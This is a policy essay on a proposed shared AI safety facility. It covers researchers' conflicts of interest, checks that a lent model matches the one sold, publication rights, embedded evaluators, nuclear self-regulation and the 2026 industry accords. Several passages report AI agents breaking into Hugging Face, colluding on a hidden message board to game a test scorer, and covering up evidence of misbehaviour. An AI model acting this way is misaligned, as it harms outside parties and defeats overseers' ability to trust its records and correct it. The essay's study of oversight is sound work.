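In early December 2026, SAFA still appeared to be a plan. One news aggregator has said that a joint body already exists, but The Information had reported only an intention to create one, and a search of news up to 4 December found no report of a launch. The three companies' target was early 2027.

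If the companies launch SAFA, they could address critics' concerns about access fairly easily. SAFA could admit any developer whose model passes a published threshold. It could let an independent panel set the threshold and could give smaller developers a seat while it is written. Competition law is another reason to keep access open, since the lawyers' advice in Mondaq includes checking whether a collaboration shuts others out.

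### Researchers with two employers

Whoever owns the facility will have to hire from a small group of people, many of whom work for its members. Ho and colleagues suggested dual appointments, in which researchers work for the facility without leaving their jobs, to avoid taking safety staff away from the developers.

Dual appointments divide researchers' time but do not add to it. If A has 40 safety researchers and 10 of them move to the facility, A is left with 30 and the facility gains 10. If those 10 split their time equally, A keeps the equivalent of 35 and the facility gains the equivalent of 5. The facility increases the total amount of safety research only if it attracts people who would otherwise work on something else, or if work done once for three companies replaces work that each would have done alone.

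A laboratory that no single developer controls might also keep some researchers in the field who no longer want to work for a developer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, voiced similar fears, The Straits Times reported. These two cases do not show how many researchers such a laboratory would keep.

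Dual appointments keep researchers close to the models. Someone who spends half the week at C can find out how C changed its training last month and may understand at once why the probe fails on the new version. But this closeness also creates conflicts of interest.

One of them is financial. Developers often pay their staff partly in shares. A researcher who owns $2 million of A's shares would lose $100,000 if a bad test result cut their value by 5%, and could gain if B's model did badly. Research involves many small judgements, such as whether an ambiguous answer counts as a lie, and even an honest researcher may make them in A's favour without noticing.

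Secrets are another source of conflict. A researcher employed by member A who spends a few days with member B's model might help A without repeating anything she saw, because she would know which of A's ideas B had already tried. Competing claims on her time and loyalty also affect the choice of research, since her manager at A decides on her promotion and will prefer projects that help A.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to withdraw from any decision in which one has an interest. Applied strictly, this would leave a researcher employed by both the facility and member A almost nothing to do. She could not judge A's model, because she has a reason to be lenient, or the models of members B and C, because she has a reason to be severe and might take what she learned back to A. The facility could instead have researchers with two employers develop methods on older models or models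 with public weights, and have permanent staff apply the finished methods to the members' current models. A scientist from C could still explain how C trained its model without scoring the results.

A could instead lend a researcher to the facility full-time for two years. The facility would pay her salary, and she would give up or freeze her shares and wait some months before working on related projects at A again. This removes most of the conflict, but she would no longer see how A builds its models, which was the reason for giving her two jobs. The waiting period would also discourage ambitious people, because several months away is a long time in AI.

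The top posts deserve stricter rules than the rest, because a director influences every project and cannot simply withdraw from a few. The search for SAFA's leaders shows how hard such rules are to follow. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, and Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit AI research organisation. SAFA's organisers may not have approached everyone on the list. Christiano's roles would give him useful knowledge of industry and government, but he would also be advising on standards for a company whose parent foundation he helps to govern. An advisory post would be easier to justify than an executive one, because he could declare the interest and stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

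Ho and colleagues expect the staffing problem to matter less if AI safety practice becomes an established activity, separate from research and development. A developer's own engineers could then apply well-tested procedures, as an airline's mechanics do, while researchers elsewhere improved those procedures. Few methods are that mature yet. As long as B's probe works on C's model only with its inventors' help, the facility will have to borrow them from B, which also needs them.

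## How outsiders could trust the facility's findings

A facility that borrows researchers from B and models from all three developers will publish findings that hardly anyone else can check. Suppose it reports that B's probe misses 5% of the lies told by C's newest model, and a hospital is deciding whether to buy that model. The hospital can't rerun the experiment, so before relying on the figure, it needs to know whether C lent the facility the same model it sells, along with full records. It also needs to know whether the staff could have published a figure of 35%, and whether anyone would then have had to act on it.

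### Is it the real model?

C could lend the laboratory an unusually honest version of its model and sell a different one. The two versions could also differ without any intent to cheat, because developers keep adjusting their models. The version customers use in March may differ from the one the staff tested in January.

The most direct check is to compare fingerprints of the weights. A fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if a single weight changes. The laboratory computes one for the model C lent it, and C's commercial servers compute one for the model customers are using. If those servers run in trusted execution environments, an attestation stops C from copying the expected number. If the fingerprints match, C is selling the same model that the laboratory tested.

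Without protected servers, the staff can check for a substituted model by comparing answers. They record the tested model's answers to some secret questions, then buy ordinary access to the commercial version and ask it the same questions, with randomness switched off. If a substitute would answer 3% of questions differently, the chance that 100 questions show no difference is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Filters, standing instructions and rounding on different hardware can also change an answer, so a difference doesn't prove substitution, and C should get a chance to explain it.

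The staff have to hide these questions from C, which could otherwise direct them to the model it lent. C may reasonably want to inspect them, and it has secrets of its own. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing of commercial AI, calls this a mutual privacy problem. Let *P* be the information that a party wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other. For C and the evaluators E, the problem is mutual when

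*P*(C) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅ and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(C) ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. A contract that only protects the developer's secrets leaves half of the problem unsolved.

Records are harder to check than weights because the staff cannot fingerprint a file they have never received. C might leave out the training run in which the lying began. To make this harder, C's systems could put a fingerprint of each log entry into the next one and send the latest fingerprint to the laboratory every night. If C later deleted entry 40, the fingerprint in entry 41 would no longer match the entry before it. C could still keep a whole run out of the log, so the staff would also need to interview engineers privately, since they know which runs took place.

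Both the developer and its AI systems might falsify records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

### May the staff report what they find?

If C can veto publication, the hospital will see the 5% figure but not the 35% one. C can get much the same result by demanding so many cuts that nobody can follow the report. The usual proposal is to let the facility publish after a time-limited security review. C might have 14 days to review the draft and could object only on grounds listed in the founding agreement, such as unrepaired security flaws, customer data or details that would help someone copy the model. It could then remove the detail of which layer the probe works best on, but not the miss rate. An outside reviewer would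 settle disputes within another week, and the report would state whether any cuts affected its conclusions. Hazardous results would still go through the facility's own review.

METR sent the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a draft one week before publication, as notice, not for approval. But METR acknowledged that it still faced pressure. Because it relies on good relations with the companies, it offered them a "silent exit option", apparently a way to drop out without public notice, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. The staff of a shared facility would face similar pressure whenever a member could stop lending models.

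Secure funding removes only part of this pressure. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on developers for access and model usage. A shared facility with its dues paid in advance would be just as dependent on its members. This is another reason to require C to keep its model available for a fixed period after an unwelcome report.

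Researchers who report problems also need protection. A scientist on loan from C may know that C withheld a training run, and a permanent employee may see the director soften a finding to keep a member happy. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids large AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it may not cover people who work for a separate laboratory. The founding agreement could let staff take concerns to the independent directors or a regulator without asking permission, and bar the facility and its members from punishing them for it. A loaned scientist would also need a guarantee that she can return to her job.

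### Must anyone act on a finding?

C might learn that the probe misses 35% of its model's lies and keep selling the model. The facility should probably not have the power to stop the sales, because a joint agreement to delay releases could violate competition law, but it can require C to respond to the finding.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to those he receives. An AI facility could give a member 30 days to repair a fault, dispute the finding, or accept the risk and publish its reasons. A committee of the member's board would have to sign the response, and the facility would publish a list of overdue responses. If a fault could cause serious harm within days, the member would have to respond sooner and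 the facility would inform the government at once.

A written answer doesn't make the model honest. C might reply that the model's benefits outweigh its dishonesty, and the hospital would then have to judge for itself. Only a law or a regulator could forbid the sale.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

Amodei promised in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring in embedded evaluators at Anthropic, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

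METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve company policies it compared stated an intention to have some form of internal or external oversight. In 2025, Anthropic also showed METR unpublished material, including an unredacted risk report and a draft internal review of it, and let METR interview key employees. METR criticised a case that Anthropic had already written, whereas an embedded evaluator could look for problems that the company hadn't put in its report.

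The terms took a month to emerge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Under the arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

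- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators at the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
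- The highest tier adds employee-like access to similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator there so far.

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic may also have such details removed from METR's reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. These are strong publication rights, though the ban on architecture could still block the deception experiment, because activations reveal some of the architecture.

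The plan is weaker on independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. A shared facility would have an advantage in independence, because no single member would choose the staff who examine its model.

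Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. He worries about the volume of material to review. For a sense of scale, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's breach. METR's six employees would need about 235 working days to read that many if each read 100 a day.

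By early December, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed such reports before the new arrangement, so these reviews don't yet show what employee-like access adds. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's contracts with Apollo Research and three other assessors followed in November.

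### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The fullest test of outside scrutiny so far came before any of these promises. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's premises.

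The investigators studied the agents' transcripts and the messages the agents had exchanged on a hidden board. They pointed out gaps in the first set of records, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them more comprehensive transcripts, which METR (2026) says greatly strengthened the report. They published it ten days later. OpenAI responded well in this case, but the investigators had no right to the missing records and might not have noticed a better-hidden gap.

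OpenAI set some of the limits, asking the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report itself gives 26 June as the start of the period in scope. Either way, the period leaves out May, when, by OpenAI's own account, the behaviour behind the breach emerged. Outsiders could examine how the agents behaved in July but could not check OpenAI's explanation of where the behaviour came from. In July METR had asked for investigations into which "motives" drove an incident and how training had produced them, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

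The amount of material also limited the investigation. The investigators couldn't read it all, so they used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns, and they disclosed this as a weakness, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and a model may fail to detect tricks used by agents with the same training. In addition, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* by the software company noze.

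OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of text they can't see, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

Outside investigators put the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face at roughly 700, where people had previously believed there were one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had reported in July that its agents wanted to steal the solutions to a hacking test, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored the test worked. The motive affects the remedy because a developer can lock away the answers to a test, but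 agents that want to fool the scorer will have the same motive in any task that a program marks.

The two reports that appeared on 26 August aren't fully independent of each other, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' assessment informed its own analysis. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board. The criticism of the terms seems fair, though the investigation still corrected the public account in ways that OpenAI can't have welcomed. A shared facility could agree on the period, records and publication rules for an investigation before an accident, when no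 member knows whose model will cause it.

### How nuclear operators police each other

The American nuclear industry is a well-known example of successful self-policing. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US commercial reactor operator is a member.

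About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators visits each plant. They watch the crews at work for a week or more, interview them, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. But the industry's chief executives learn at private meetings how each plant has done, and none of them wants to have the worst plant.

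A poor INPO rating can cost an operator money as well as embarrass it. American operators buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own together, which requires them to be INPO members and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. Operators can't go without insurance, because federal rules require them to carry enough to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor.

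INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who described the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought INPO worked because an accident at one plant would threaten all the others and because the NRC could step in when persuasion failed.

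The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. In 1980 the average American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once. Reactors' output also rose, from under 60% of its potential to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because every operator joined it and several other things changed in the same years. The NRC tightened its rules, operators replaced equipment, and electricity markets began to reward plants that ran without interruption. With no similar plants outside INPO for comparison, its effect can't be separated from theirs.

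INPO's inspections have also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

AI developers lack most of what made INPO effective. In 1979 most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions and could usually recover the cost of safety measures from their customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, so if C's model causes an accident, A and B may gain business. A bad enough accident could still bring strict laws for every developer, but a reactor operator could expect an accident elsewhere to hurt its own plant much sooner.

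They have no comparable insurance either. Suppose C paid a premium of $10 million a year and a poor rating raised it by half. Repairing the fault would save C $5 million a year, a weak incentive if the repair delays a model that earns $50 million a week. The insurer would have more influence if C needed insurance to operate, as reactor owners do.

The largest gap is the lack of a regulator that can require testing. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order states that it creates no licence or permit requirement, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The public may also not learn what the government finds, because the government accepts confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for these tests,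 according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

Inspections every two years would also be too slow for AI, as the smallpox committee's yearly meetings would be.

Offshore drilling shows the risk of copying INPO without these conditions. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for oil companies and warned against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. The industry still put its Center for Offshore Safety under the lobby.

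A facility that copied INPO exactly would leave the hospital without an answer, because INPO doesn't publish its ratings. Confidentiality may help operators improve, but it gives outsiders no evidence that they have. An AI facility could keep its detailed notes between the staff and each developer, as INPO does, but publish the miss rates.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

Most leading developers made two sets of promises about outside scrutiny in the autumn of 2026. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and the Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November.

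| | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Outside scrutiny | Each company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Companies permit some independent testing, which should cover malicious use and loss of control |
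| Publication | No duty to publish audit results | Results that aren't sensitive go into a public directory |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Penalties | None | None announced |

Under the Accord, a company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and must make sure that somebody fixes the problems. The signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Signatories also don't have to publish what the auditors find, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The Accord gives the auditors no right to speak publicly.

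The four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that no government lawyer would accept either word. The accord's wording is somewhat stronger elsewhere, where it states that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a commitment without a penalty or a published result is hard for outsiders to enforce. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight goes.

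On 3 December the administration and the companies added deadlines. By the end of the month, Reuters reported, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models out of systems they shouldn't enter. The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, also the target date for the board committees' reviews. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. This may do little harm if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own rules.

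The Accord allows for a shared facility, because A, B and C could all hire the same laboratory as their auditor. But it is doubtful that the laboratory would count as independent if the three companies also governed it.

The Paris signatories went further on publication, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced the directory of results without a timetable or sanctions. BetaKit reported that the companies also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risks and to shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Without the American government's backing, the promise of independent testing could be overridden by a request like the one that cut off AISI in September.

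Some of these promises could still become legally enforceable. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission might act against a developer that advertised an independent audit but never had one. California's Senate Bill 53 offers a more direct route. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If C wrote into its framework that the shared facility would test each new model and that C would respond to the findings within 30 days, the state could enforce those promises. But C decides what goes into its framework, and a company that earns billions could afford the fine.
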